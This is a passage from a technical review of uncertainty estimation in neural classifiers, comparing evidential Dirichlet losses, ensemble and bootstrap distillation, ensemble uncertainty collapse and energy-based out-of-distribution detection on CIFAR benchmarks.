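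With these weights alone, a network could make all of its errors add little to the loss by raising its evidence for every class. The loss therefore includes a second term that grows as evidence accumulates and is based on the determinant of the same matrix. This term puts the loss outside the scope of Theorem 5.1.

Although the theorem does not cover this method, its loss still does not account for sample size, because each example contributes a term that depends only on the output and the label. This supports Shen and colleagues' unproved expectation that the network fits an arbitrary target. They did not include this method among the four they trained on samples of different sizes.

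The benchmark scores do not settle the matter, and they conflict on whether the Fisher-information loss improves on the 2018 method. Yoon and Kim's *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* lists results in which the newer loss raises CIFAR-10 accuracy from 83.6% to 89.2% and the score for detecting SVHN images from 79.1% to 83.0%. Shen and colleagues ran both methods themselves and found the opposite order for SVHN, with an AUROC of 91.3% for the Fisher-information loss and 96.2% for the 2018 method. The two comparisons use different scores and training set-ups.

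In another experiment, Shen and colleagues replaced the KL-based loss with a cruder one that has no connection to Bayesian inference. It minimises the squared distance between ln α and the logarithm of a hand-picked target, which is 1 + ν for the correct class and 1 for the others. For a fair coin with ν = 100, the minimum is Dir(10.05, 10.05). Its total concentration, which measures how certain the prediction is, is about 20, compared with 102 under the KL-based loss. Networks trained with the crude loss still detected unfamiliar images about as well, so a good detection score does not show that the width of the Dirichlet is meaningful.

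### Training examples that stop contributing

These arguments all concern the minimum of a loss, which a real network may never reach. Pandey and Yu (2023) showed that evidential networks can stop learning from some of their training examples. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) extends that work to more kinds of network and more tasks.

The cause is the function that turns a network's raw outputs into non-negative evidence. By the chain rule, the training signal for a raw output is the slope of the loss with respect to the evidence, multiplied by the slope of the evidence with respect to the raw output. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and so has zero slope for them. If all the raw outputs for an image are negative, the image has no evidence for any class and its training signal is zero, even if the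 network has misclassified it.

Smoother functions weaken the signal gradually. The slope of an exponential function equals the evidence itself, while the slope of softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, is 1 − exp(−evidence). Both slopes are about 0.01 when the evidence is 0.01, but when the evidence is 1, the exponential has a slope of 1 and softplus 0.63. Pandey and colleagues likewise find that the exponential gives stronger gradients at low evidence. In their tests, a ReLU network with the squared-error loss reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 points below an ordinary classifier.

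Sensoy and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem. Their penalty pushes examples that the network can't classify towards zero evidence, so they raised its weight gradually to keep such examples from settling there before the network could learn them. The analysis by Pandey and colleagues implies that an example that does reach zero evidence may stay there.

Uncertainty on such examples can also fail to shrink with more data, for a different reason than in Theorem 5.1. If a ReLU network assigns no evidence to any image of a rare bird, a thousand more photographs that land in the same region provide no training signal. Their vacuity stays at 1 unless learning from other images moves them out of that region.

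Pandey and colleagues add a term to the loss that encourages evidence for the correct class, which restores the training signal from these examples. This could let a network learn from new data that it would otherwise have ignored. But raising the evidence on each example gives the network no information about how many examples there are, and they do not claim that it does. They describe their work on training dynamics as "orthogonal" to research on the reliability of evidential uncertainty, and regard high uncertainty near class boundaries as an intended feature of the original design.

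### A richer output distribution

Yoon and Kim blame the Dirichlet distribution itself, which they consider too rigid for ambiguous inputs. Their network outputs a flexible Dirichlet distribution, which is a weighted mixture:

Σₖ wₖ Dir(α + τeₖ)

The weights wₖ add up to one, and τ sets how far each component shifts towards its own class. The network outputs α, w and τ for each input. If τ is 1 and each wₖ equals αₖ divided by the sum of the α's, the mixture reduces to the ordinary Dir(α).

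The mixture can represent uncertainty that a single Dirichlet distribution with the same parameters cannot. With two classes, α = (1, 1), τ = 10 and equal weights, the mixture is half Dir(11, 1) and half Dir(1, 11). Its average prediction is 50/50, the same as for Dir(6, 6), but the mixture has a peak at each end. Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty by summing the variances of the class probabilities, which gives 0.36 for the mixture and 0.04 for Dir(6, 6).

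Whether two peaks are appropriate depends on what kind of ambiguity the image has. Yoon and Kim show a handwritten digit that could be a 7 or a 9, for which their network's distribution has peaks near both classes. These peaks suit a learner who thinks nearly everyone would give the digit the same label but doesn't know whether it would be 7 or 9. If annotators are evenly split, a learner who had seen thousands of their labels would have a single narrow peak at a probability of one half for each class. Yoon and Kim want epistemic uncertainty to be higher for ambiguous digits than for clean ones, but it need not be higher once the network has enough data on both.

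Their Bayesian justification also contains a slip in Lemma 4.1, which updates a flexible Dirichlet distribution on new labels by adding the label counts to α and leaving τ and the weights w unchanged. With α = (1, 1), τ = 1 and equal weights, the distribution is flat, so observing one head should give Dir(2, 1), with an average heads probability of 2/3. The lemma's rule gives 0.625 because the correct update also changes the weights. The experiments do not depend on this update, because the network outputs the weights directly.

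For training, Yoon and Kim drop the KL penalty. Their loss is the expected squared error under the mixture plus the squared error of the weights w. If m is the average prediction and V is the reported epistemic uncertainty, the average loss at an input with true class probabilities η is

‖m − η‖² + V + ‖w − η‖² + constant

None of the three terms can be negative, and a flexible network can bring them all arbitrarily close to zero by matching m and w to η and letting α grow without limit. The ideal output is therefore a point mass, with no epistemic uncertainty at any sample size. Jürgens and colleagues proved the same for outer losses without a penalty, and the result still holds for the richer distribution.

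In practice, though, this network's epistemic uncertainty did fall with more data. Yoon and Kim trained it on CIFAR-10 subsets of between 500 and 50,000 images, and its average epistemic uncertainty over a fixed test set decreased with each increase in subset size. The 2018 method and DAEDL, their earlier method, which uses feature density at prediction time, showed inconsistent trends. This is the most direct evidence for the single-network view, and it covers a hundredfold range of training data, compared with tenfold in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

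If the ideal output is a point mass, something must keep the network from reaching it. Yoon and Kim apply spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input. They note that it also limits the size of α and so partly serves as a penalty. A network with this limit can't choose its output freely at each training image. It might give a test image more evidence when many training images lie close by, which would be a legitimate way for uncertainty to respond to data. But none of the paper's theorems relates uncertainty to sample size.

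The decline could also have less interesting causes. One is that the variance of a class probability depends on the average prediction as well as the concentration, and shrinks as predictions become more decisive. For an ordinary ten-class Dirichlet distribution with a fixed total concentration, raising the average probability of the top class from 50% to 90%, with the rest split equally among the other classes, cuts the summed variance by a factor of 3.8. More training data makes a network more accurate and usually more decisive, so the variance can fall steadily even if the concentration never changes. Mutual information, which Shen and colleagues used, is much less sensitive to this effect. At a total concentration of 110, the same change would lower it by less than 15%.

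Training time is another possible cause. If the loss keeps falling as the distribution narrows, further training will keep narrowing it, and larger training sets usually mean more updates. The penalised losses in Shen and colleagues' experiment have a finite minimum, so extra updates matter less there. To separate these explanations, one could fix the number of updates and report the total concentration (α plus τ) on the test images alongside the variance. It would also help to vary the output distribution, the loss and the normalisation one at a time, since Yoon and Kim's method differs from the 2018 one in all three.

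The method reaches 69.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.9% for the 2018 method. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the score for detecting SVHN images rises from 79.1% to 91.2%. On a mixture of clean and ambiguous digits, the full method also beats versions in which Yoon and Kim fixed w, τ or both. These results are good evidence that the extra parameters help with classification and detection. Yoon and Kim are more cautious about epistemic uncertainty, and concede that the method still needs external regularisation to control it.

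### A Bayesian reading of the width

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend evidential networks by reinterpreting their outputs. They use a generalised form of Bayes' rule that gives each observation an adjustable weight. If a label counts ν times instead of once, a prior Dir(α₀) and a label from class t give Dir(α₀ + νeₜ). Shen and colleagues derived the same target but considered it arbitrary. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a posterior with a weighted likelihood, and they treat the network's evidence as pseudo-counts that it has learned to assign to each input. On this reading, Pandey and Yu's extra term makes each correctly classified example count for more.

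Treating each label as ν observations works for one label but not for several at the same input. Under this reading, n labels should give Dir(α₀ + νnη). With ν = 100 and ten labels, Bayes' rule would add the counts to get 1,000 pseudo-observations, but training gives 100 because it averages the labels' targets.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that the width shrinks with more data. They derive an approximation for mutual information when the total concentration is large,

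mutual information ≈ (C − 1)/(2S)

and show that the summed variance also falls in proportion to 1/S for given average predictions. All of the usual measures therefore stay put if training fixes S. They accept the critics' finding that evidential networks do not bring epistemic uncertainty to zero even with unlimited data, and propose to call the width distributional uncertainty, following Malinin and Gales.

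The new name makes the terminology consistent, but without the claim that made the width useful for deciding whether to collect more data. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, epistemic uncertainty comes from the range of network weights that are plausible given the training set. An evidential network uses a single set of weights, so it has no epistemic uncertainty in this sense, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

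## The view that the uncertainty must come from several trained models

Shen and colleagues think the problem comes from using a single set of weights. In their view, a distribution over class probabilities can measure lack of knowledge only if it reflects how much the training data narrow the range of possible models, and a method that keeps only one model does not represent this.

Their argument starts from the full Bayesian prediction. For a training set D, network weights w and a vector of class probabilities p, the probability of label t at input x is

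P(t | x, D) = ∫∫ pₜ f(p | x, w) g(w | D) dp dw

Here g describes how plausible each setting of the weights is after training on D, and f is the Dirichlet distribution that a network with weights w outputs at x. As data accumulate, fewer settings remain plausible and g narrows. Evidential methods replace g with a point mass at the trained weights. The data still determine those weights, but the formula no longer shows how many other settings were plausible. The width of f has to reflect that number instead, but the training loss pulls f towards Dir(α₀ + νη), which doesn't depend on it.

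This explains where the information is lost, but a single network can still make the predictions. Shen and colleagues propose using many models to work out how wide the distribution should be, then training one Dirichlet network to reproduce that width.

### Distilling many models into one

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) introduced this approach, abbreviated EnD². Ordinary distillation trains one network to copy the average prediction of an ensemble, while EnD² trains it to copy the disagreement among the ensemble's members as well.

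An engineer first trains a set of ordinary classifiers, 100 in their experiments, and runs each one on every training input. Each photograph then comes with 100 vectors of class probabilities in place of one label. Finally, the engineer trains a Dirichlet network to give these vectors a high density. If p⁽ᵐ⁾ is the prediction of model m at an input, the loss there is

loss = Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(S) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1) × (average over m of ln pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾)

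Setting the slope to zero gives, for each class,

ψ(αₖ) − ψ(S) = average over m of ln pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾

The network learns to match the average of ln pₖ under its Dirichlet distribution to the models' average log-probabilities. The total concentration S grows without limit if all the models agree exactly, but otherwise settles at a finite value that does not depend on a penalty weight.

Most evidential losses compare the network's output with a label, but distillation compares it with the probability vectors predicted by several trained models. Those vectors depend on the training set, so if models trained on more data agree more closely, the S that minimizes the loss rises.

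Distillation scores probability vectors, so the network gets direct examples of the distribution it has to learn. Bengs and colleagues argued in 2023 that virtually no loss for second-order distributions can be proper. Shen and colleagues reply that this does not rule out distillation, because the argument covers losses that score only a label, drawn from a probability vector that is itself drawn from the target distribution.

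Training is still delicate because the classifiers' predictions for training images mostly lie near the corners of the space of probability vectors, where one class has nearly all the probability, while an untrained Dirichlet network puts most of its density near the centre. Malinin and colleagues therefore start by softening both distributions, dividing the raw outputs by a temperature that they gradually lower to 1. Shen and colleagues start at a temperature of 5 and reach 1 after 30 passes through CIFAR-10, or 60 through CIFAR-100.

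The distilled network keeps part of the ensemble's improvement in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Malinin and colleagues measured an error rate of 30.4% for individual networks, 26.3% for an ensemble of 100 and 27.9% for the distilled network. The distilled network reproduces the ensemble's disagreement less reliably. On artificial data with three spiral arms, its epistemic uncertainty was low in some regions far from any training point. Malinin and colleagues corrected this by adding a ring of distant points to the training data, with the ensemble's predictions for them, which required no labels.

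On unfamiliar images the error was reversed, and the distilled network's uncertainty estimates were consistently higher than the ensemble's. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's predictions form shapes that a Dirichlet distribution cannot match, such as several clusters or a crescent. The loss heavily penalises a distribution that gives almost no density to even one model's prediction, so the network covers them all with a distribution that is too wide.

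For familiar inputs, the more serious problem is that an ensemble's members usually disagree less on images they trained on than on new ones. A network that learns from the training images can therefore learn too narrow a distribution and apply it to new images.

### Random starts, dropout and resampled data

Distillation copies whatever disagreement the models have, so its value depends on why they differ. In EnD², they differ because each has its own random starting weights and training path. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (S2D; Fathullah and Gales, 2022) uses random dropout in a single network. In Shen and colleagues' version, the single network makes 100 predictions for each input with different parts disturbed or switched off, and a Dirichlet network learns the spread of those predictions.

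Shen and colleagues add a third source, called bootstrap distillation. Each model trains on its own random subset of the data, so the models differ partly because their training examples differ. Shen and colleagues took the idea from the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, which requires new training sets that engineers rarely have.

A coin-toss example shows how much the source matters. Each model is a single number, the share of heads in its training data. The table gives the standard deviation of the models' predictions when exactly half of the n original tosses landed heads. The classical bootstrap draws n tosses with replacement from the original n. The next column uses subsets of 80% of the tosses, the proportion that Shen and colleagues chose.

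| Tosses n | Random starts | Classical bootstrap | 80% subsets | Bayesian counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.083 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

If several models learn a coin's probability of heads from the same tosses, starting them at different random values gives no uncertainty, even after one toss, because they all arrive at the observed share of heads. Deep networks with different random starts disagree only because the loss has many different minima. Their disagreement may track lack of knowledge, but it isn't guaranteed to.

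Dropout can have the opposite problem, where the uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose a network with a single weight predicts a coin's log-odds of heads, and dropout switches the weight off half of the time. With the weight off, the prediction is 50% heads. If 90% of the tosses landed heads, training sets the weight so that the prediction is 90% when it is on. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.2, whether there were ten tosses or ten thousand. A larger network can learn to depend less on any one weight, so this need not happen in practice. But the dropout loss, like an evidential loss, has the same minimum for any number of tosses with the same share of heads.

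With both forms of resampling, the spread shrinks at the right rate. But the 80% subsets give only about half the correct standard deviation, because any two of them share most of their data. A Dirichlet distribution with that spread would have a total concentration of about 4n, as if the coin had been tossed four times as often. For a coin, doubling each model's deviation from the average would correct this. For networks, the error is harder to predict because random starting weights and the order of the training examples can also make the models disagree.

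Resampling also handles two problems that adjusting the penalty weight could not solve. In the collection with 5 photographs of a rare bird, an 80% subset contains four of them on average, but some subsets contain only two or three, so the models may disagree about the bird. Adding 90,000 photographs of cats and dogs does not remove that variation. The engineer also does not have to decide which photographs count as similar, because if removing one photograph changes the prediction for another, the models' disagreement will reflect it.

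Training on subsets also helps with distillation. With 100 subsets, any given photograph is missing from the training data of about 20 models. The spread of predictions for a training image therefore includes some from models that have not seen it, which should reduce the shortage of disagreement that Malinin and colleagues noticed.

### The bootstrap experiment

To test their method, Shen and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of the CIFAR-10 training data, each with 80% of the images, and trained a classifier on each with ordinary cross-entropy. They then distilled the 100 classifiers into a single Dirichlet network and repeated the procedure for training sets of different sizes. The network's average epistemic uncertainty on test images fell with each increase in training data.

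This is good evidence that a single Dirichlet network can produce an epistemic uncertainty that shrinks with more data if it has a suitable target. Shen and colleagues also describe the uncertainty as "eventually vanishing", which an experiment on finite training sets can't establish. Nor does the experiment test whether the uncertainty is the right size, since a method whose standard deviation was always half the correct value would produce the same downward trend.

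Training 100 classifiers on 80% of the data takes roughly as much computation as training 80 on all of it, and distillation adds more. After training, prediction takes little computation because it uses only the distilled network. The extra training may therefore be easier to justify for a model that is trained once and used millions of times than for one that is retrained every week.

Shen and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 bootstrap models and found that using more models detected unfamiliar images better, especially with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset. We would expect this from sampling error alone. If predictions at an input follow a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from 5 models is typically off by about 35%, compared with 24% for 10 models and 7% for 100.

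Many models can be distilled into one network without storing them all. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes doing this with about 100,000 models and a Dirichlet network, which learns from the models as they are produced. The models come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to training so that the weights keep moving between plausible settings. This sampling is a fourth source of spread, closer to the Bayesian formula than the other three.

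The theory is less developed than the experiments. Shen and colleagues say it is relatively easy to argue that bootstrap uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data, but they leave a fuller analysis for large networks to future work. They expect it to show that a network's predictions across training samples approach a normal distribution whose variance shrinks to zero. Their broader case also relies on the assumption that, as data grow, the plausible models come to agree on familiar inputs but still disagree on unfamiliar ones. Whether trained networks behave this way has to be tested, and the results for ordinary ensembles are mixed.

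### Ensembles that lose their uncertainty

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. Above about 1,000 training images, mutual information on test images fell as the training set grew, as expected, but below that it rose. With very few training images, it was also about the same for correct and incorrect predictions, so it did not help identify mistakes.

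They then varied network size and training-set size together, using simpler networks with two hidden layers. Both ensembles and dropout became less uncertain with more data on handwritten digits, but neither did so consistently on CIFAR-10. Large networks trained on few images should have been the most uncertain, since many settings of their weights could fit the data, but their uncertainty was low. Their accuracy did not collapse, and for a fixed training set the larger networks were more accurate. For large networks trained on few images, and for small networks trained on many, mutual information was worse than chance at separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

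Fellaji and Pennerath leave the cause open. Each network may be too unsure for their disagreement to show up in the mutual information. Two networks that both predict 50/50 have a mutual information of zero, even if neither has learned anything, while two that predict 90/10 and 10/90 have 0.37 nats. Training length may contribute, because the simpler networks made 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 data whatever its size. Those trained on few images therefore had far fewer weight updates and may have stayed closer to their initial, uninformative predictions.

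Bootstrap models are also ordinary classifiers, so a network distilled from them could inherit the same fault when the training set is very small. Users most need an estimate of epistemic uncertainty when they have so little data.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes an explanation for the effect of network size. Suppose an engineer builds several ensembles and treats the average prediction of each as one model. If the predictions of individual networks have a standard deviation of 0.1 at some input, the averages of 12 networks have a standard deviation of about 0.03. With very large ensembles, the disagreement between them almost disappears, even though no data have been added.

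The lost uncertainty has moved inside the ensembles. By the chain rule for mutual information,

total disagreement = disagreement between ensembles + average disagreement within them

Kirsch split 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on unfamiliar images of house numbers fell towards zero. The full set of 24 classifiers still disagreed as much as before, so the experiment shows that the reported uncertainty depends on what counts as one model, not that ordinary ensembles are faulty.

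Kirsch suggests that wide networks average over many internal units and so act like ensembles themselves. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. Consistent with this, when Kirsch widened the networks in ten-network ensembles trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also cites a theory in which infinitely wide networks learn the same function from different random starts, but calls the connection speculative. The theory predicts this only if the networks' initial outputs are negligible. With ordinary random initial outputs, it allows the networks to differ on inputs away from their training data.

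For more direct evidence, Kirsch tried to recover separate models from one wide network. The method learned ten masks, each of which keeps some of the network's weights, and rewarded masks that differed from one another while still fitting the training data. The ten smaller networks disagreed nearly as much as an ensemble of ten wide networks trained separately. That is a lot of disagreement for a single trained network, but it is hard to interpret because the method rewarded different masks. A stronger reward could produce more disagreement from the same data, much as a larger penalty weight widens a Dirichlet distribution. The comparison ensemble had also already lost much of its uncertainty because its networks were wide. Kirsch acknowledges that the experiment does not prove the explanation.

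These results count most heavily against random starts and dropout. Averaging over many random starts removes the disagreement caused by the starts, but if each ensemble trains on its own resample of the data, the averages still differ because the data differ. Resampling should therefore avoid at least this form of collapse. It doesn't if the resampling takes place inside each ensemble, as it usually does in a random forest, where every tree has its own sample. Kirsch found that ensembles of random forests also collapse.

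Lower disagreement in larger networks is also not always an error. If wide networks give more stable predictions across training samples, a method that measures this variation should report less of it. The prediction can still be wrong, since models that agree may share the same bias. Fellaji and Pennerath's finding on small training sets is harder to justify, because uncertainty rose with more data while the architecture stayed fixed.

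### One network with a latent index

Training many separate networks is not the only way to represent many hypotheses. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, give one network two extra random inputs. They write its output as

Y = g(x; z, ε)

The index z selects a hypothesis about how outputs depend on inputs, and ε supplies the randomness that remains within that hypothesis. For a coin, each value of z could stand for a different bias, and ε would determine the result of the toss. Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the output Y and z, or how much one would learn about the output from knowing the hypothesis. Training changes only the network's weights, not the distribution of z, and the uncertainty shrinks if the output comes to depend less on z.

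Guilhoto and colleagues prove that this mutual information goes to zero with unlimited data if the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values. The result depends mostly on the second condition, because at the correct values almost every z gives the true distribution, so the hypotheses agree. The theorem does not establish that training will find these values, or how fast uncertainty falls as the parameters approach them.

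The theorem also permits a network that ignores z from the beginning, provided the network learns the true distribution. Such a network would report no epistemic uncertainty even after a single example. Bengs and colleagues' monotonicity requirement excludes this case, because uncertainty has to start above zero to fall. The design must therefore make the network's output depend on z when data are scarce, for example by training the network on a different sample of the data for each value of z.

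This counts as one model or many, depending on whether one counts sets of weights or functions. A network that takes z as an input has one set of weights, but each value of z gives a different function of x, and measuring the disagreement means running the network for several values of z. In the method that Guilhoto and colleagues test, z is the index of a network in an ensemble, so the system has many models by either count. Each member is a mixture density network, which predicts a weighted sum of bell curves.

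Their experiments concern active learning, in which the model chooses which examples people should label next. On three regression problems, choosing examples by a lower bound on the mutual information matched or beat every alternative they tried. This supports using the estimate to rank examples, but the lower bound need not go to zero. When all members predict the same single bell curve for a one-dimensional output, the formula for the bound gives about −0.15 nats.

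An ordinary evidential network also fits the two-index description. A random number z picks a probability vector from Dir(α), and ε picks a label from that vector. The network could make z irrelevant, as the theorem requires for a process with fixed class probabilities, by letting its total concentration grow without limit. But with a positive penalty weight, the loss has its minimum at Dir(1 + νη), where z still matters however much data there is. Like a network distilled from 100 bootstrap models, this network has a single set of weights, but its training target makes the theorem's second condition fail.

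## The view that only the ranking of inputs matters

Many applications use an uncertainty estimate only to rank inputs. If a network gives every familiar photograph a vacuity of 0.001 and every unfamiliar one a vacuity above 0.01, an engineer can separate the two groups perfectly, even though neither number measures what the network knows. Doubling or squaring every vacuity would keep the same ranking, so the AUROC would not change. On this view, a fixed width does no harm and may even help, because inputs whose uncertainty departs from a constant level are easy to spot.

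The critics of evidential networks accept much of this view. Jürgens and colleagues list three tasks that need only relative uncertainty: detecting out-of-distribution inputs, resisting adversarial attacks and choosing which examples to label next. They think this "probably explains" why evidential networks do well on them, and they note that most designers of these methods use the scores without interpreting them further. Shen and colleagues likewise say that practitioners can still use evidential networks to detect unfamiliar data efficiently.

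Some researchers now use the method openly as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) models clicks on search results and recommendations. It treats the probability of a click as the chance that a user looks at a position on the page, multiplied by the chance that the user finds the item there attractive, and gives each factor a Beta distribution instead of a single value. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis show that point masses maximise their training objective, because the average likelihood under a distribution can't exceed the likelihood at the best single values. They use the method anyway, citing the argument by Meinert and colleagues that it provides a reasonable proxy for uncertainty.

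They wanted distributions, however, because existing click models don't indicate how much confidence to place in a prediction. A ranking can show that one prediction is less certain than another, but not whether either is certain enough to rely on.

### Evidential networks as energy-based detectors

Shen and colleagues explain the good detection results by comparing evidential networks with a method that doesn't involve Dirichlet distributions. In 2020, Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed detecting unfamiliar inputs by their energy. If an ordinary classifier has a raw output zₖ for each class, the energy of input x is

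E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Energy is low when at least one raw output is large. Softmax removes this information. For example, raw outputs of (12, 6) and (2, −4) both give the first class a probability of 99.75%, but their energies are about −12 and −2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also notes that softmax probabilities compare the known classes with each other and need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them.

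Liu's group added two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss. One applies when a familiar input's energy is above a chosen limit, and the other when an unfamiliar input's energy is below a second, higher limit.

In an evidential network with αₖ = exp(zₖ), the sum in the energy formula is the total concentration S, so

E(x) = −ln S

Vacuity is C/S, so its logarithm equals the energy plus the constant ln C, and the two scores always rank inputs the same way. Shen and colleagues match the limit for familiar inputs to −ln ν and the limit for unfamiliar inputs to −ln C, the energy of the flat distribution. With ten classes and a penalty weight of 0.0001, these limits are −9.2 and −2.3.

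The match isn't exact, because the energy penalty has no effect on a familiar input whose energy is already below the limit, whereas the evidential loss pulls S towards C + ν from both sides. Also, most evidential networks have no training term for unfamiliar inputs. Of the methods Shen and colleagues tested, only the prior network has one.

Jürgens and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the scores act as estimates of how densely the training data fill the network's feature space. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more research. Taken literally, the hypothesis fits poorly with Theorem 5.1. A density should be higher for common kinds of photograph than for rare ones, but the loss favours the same S for both. An ideally trained network could at most use S to mark where the training data lie, not how many examples lie there.

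The energy reading also makes evidential networks look less distinctive. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) proves that any softmax classifier is a simplified evidential classifier with αₖ = exp(zₖ). An engineer can therefore calculate S from a network trained without an evidential loss. But cross-entropy does not determine S, so if S separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs in such a network, the separation must come from the architecture and the course of training.

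### Detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on CIFAR-100, keeping 20% of the training images for validation. They tested whether uncertainty separated the 10,000 CIFAR test images from 10,000 images in each of four unfamiliar sets: house numbers from SVHN, clothing from Fashion-MNIST, objects from Tiny ImageNet, and corrupted versions of the CIFAR test images. The corruptions included blurring, pixel shuffling and contrast changes. They resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels and gave greyscale images three colour channels, so that the sets did not differ in image size or number of channels.

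The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs, with mutual information as the score. The columns for all four sets are simple means of the published scores.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10, mean of four sets | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100, mean of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 70.6 |
| 2018 method | 96.2 | 92.9 | 68.7 | 66.9 |
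| Posterior network | 94.4 | 91.8 | 75.9 | 67.3 |
| Fisher-information loss | 91.3 | 89.9 | 71.3 | 68.0 |
| Prior network | 72.6 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 70.6 |
| Natural posterior network | 17.8 | 20.0 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| EnD² (distilled ensemble) | 95.8 | 93.3 | 78.1 | 75.7 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the best evidence for the ranking view. Bootstrap distillation, which needs 100 trained classifiers, scored 97.2% against SVHN and 94.9% on average, which was no better than Belief Matching on SVHN and barely better overall. Yet Belief Matching is one of the methods whose mutual information stayed flat as the training set grew. A network can therefore detect out-of-distribution inputs very well on this benchmark even if its uncertainty does not change with the amount of training data.

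Detection is much weaker on CIFAR-100. Belief Matching's average score falls from 94.3% to 70.6%, and its score against SVHN has a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so two training runs could lead to different conclusions. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 method found corrupted images the easiest set to detect, scoring 98.7%, but it scored 50.5% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, which is chance. The CIFAR-100 networks had ten times as many classes, twice as many compressed features and up to twice as many training passes, so it is hard to say which difference caused the drop.

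EnD² had the highest CIFAR-100 average in the table, and Shen and colleagues report that EnD² and bootstrap distillation did best on that dataset. The extra models may therefore be worth training for harder problems, even for a user who cares only about ranking.

### The penalty weight and the loss

The penalty weight can matter even when only the order of inputs is important, although it mainly sets the level for familiar inputs. Shen and colleagues tested weights of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller weights gave better detection.

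A small weight widens the gap in S between familiar and unfamiliar images. With ten classes, S is 10 when the network has no evidence, while the target for familiar images is 20 at a weight of 0.1 and 10,010 at 0.0001. If the network's outputs vary randomly from image to image, the wider gap makes an unfamiliar image less likely to have a higher S than a familiar one. Part of the gain may also come from better predicted probabilities, because large weights pull them towards an even split.

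The setting in the sweep that worked best for detection also most understates the network's epistemic uncertainty about its training images, so detection conflicts with the original purpose of the width.

The choice of loss matters less. Networks trained with Shen and colleagues' crude squared-error loss on ln α roughly matched the originals at detecting both ambiguous and unfamiliar images. The ranking defence therefore supports any loss that makes S large for training images, and gives no special reason to choose one derived from Bayesian inference.

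### Inputs that the loss does not constrain

A constant level of uncertainty for familiar inputs helps only if unfamiliar inputs have higher uncertainty. Theorem 5.1 doesn't guarantee this. Without a training term for unfamiliar data, the uncertainty of unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Shen and colleagues' experiment with three clusters of points in a plane shows how this can fail. Belief Matching could not distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them, with either its own loss or the squared-error replacement. The prior network, which trains on outside examples, and the two density-based networks separated them more clearly. Belief Matching probably failed because the raw outputs of a ReLU network can keep growing along a straight line away from the data, and S grows with them.

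The order was different on CIFAR-10 images, where Belief Matching did better than the prior network and both density-based networks, although it had none of their additional safeguards. Nothing in its loss explains why it should succeed on photographs and fail on three clusters, so success on one benchmark is weak evidence about performance on another.

The prior network's low score on CIFAR-10 is surprising because it had been trained with CIFAR-100 images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. Later groups had also obtained much worse results for this method than Malinin and Gales reported. Shen and colleagues traced the discrepancy to batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales a network's internal features using their mean and variance over a batch of images. They trained prior networks with two standard architectures, VGG-16 and ResNet, and found that removing these layers improved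 detection. This may be because the mean and variance are computed over a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images during training, whereas at test time the network may receive only one kind. How well the uncertainty ranked inputs therefore depended on a routine architectural choice that most engineers would make for other reasons.

Unfamiliar images can also produce the same internal features as familiar ones, as they did in Shen and colleagues' posterior network with two compressed features. A classifier needs only the features that separate its classes. If wheels are enough to distinguish trucks from cats, a network may learn little else about trucks, and a photograph of a wheelchair could then produce the same features as a photograph of a truck. When two images have the same features, every score calculated from those features, including S, energy and mutual information, is the same for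 both, and a better loss on the final layer can't separate them.

We can estimate how much overlap a given AUROC allows. Suppose a share f of the unfamiliar images is indistinguishable from familiar ones, and the network ranks all the others correctly. The indistinguishable images have a 50% chance of outranking a random familiar image, so

AUROC = 1 − f/2

A score of 97.5% is therefore compatible with complete overlap for 5% of the unfamiliar images. Belief Matching's CIFAR-10 network scored 87.4% against Tiny ImageNet, so the share there could be as high as 25%. Some of that overlap is reasonable, since Tiny ImageNet also contains cats, dogs and cars, which a CIFAR-10 classifier should recognise.

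### Ranking one familiar input above another

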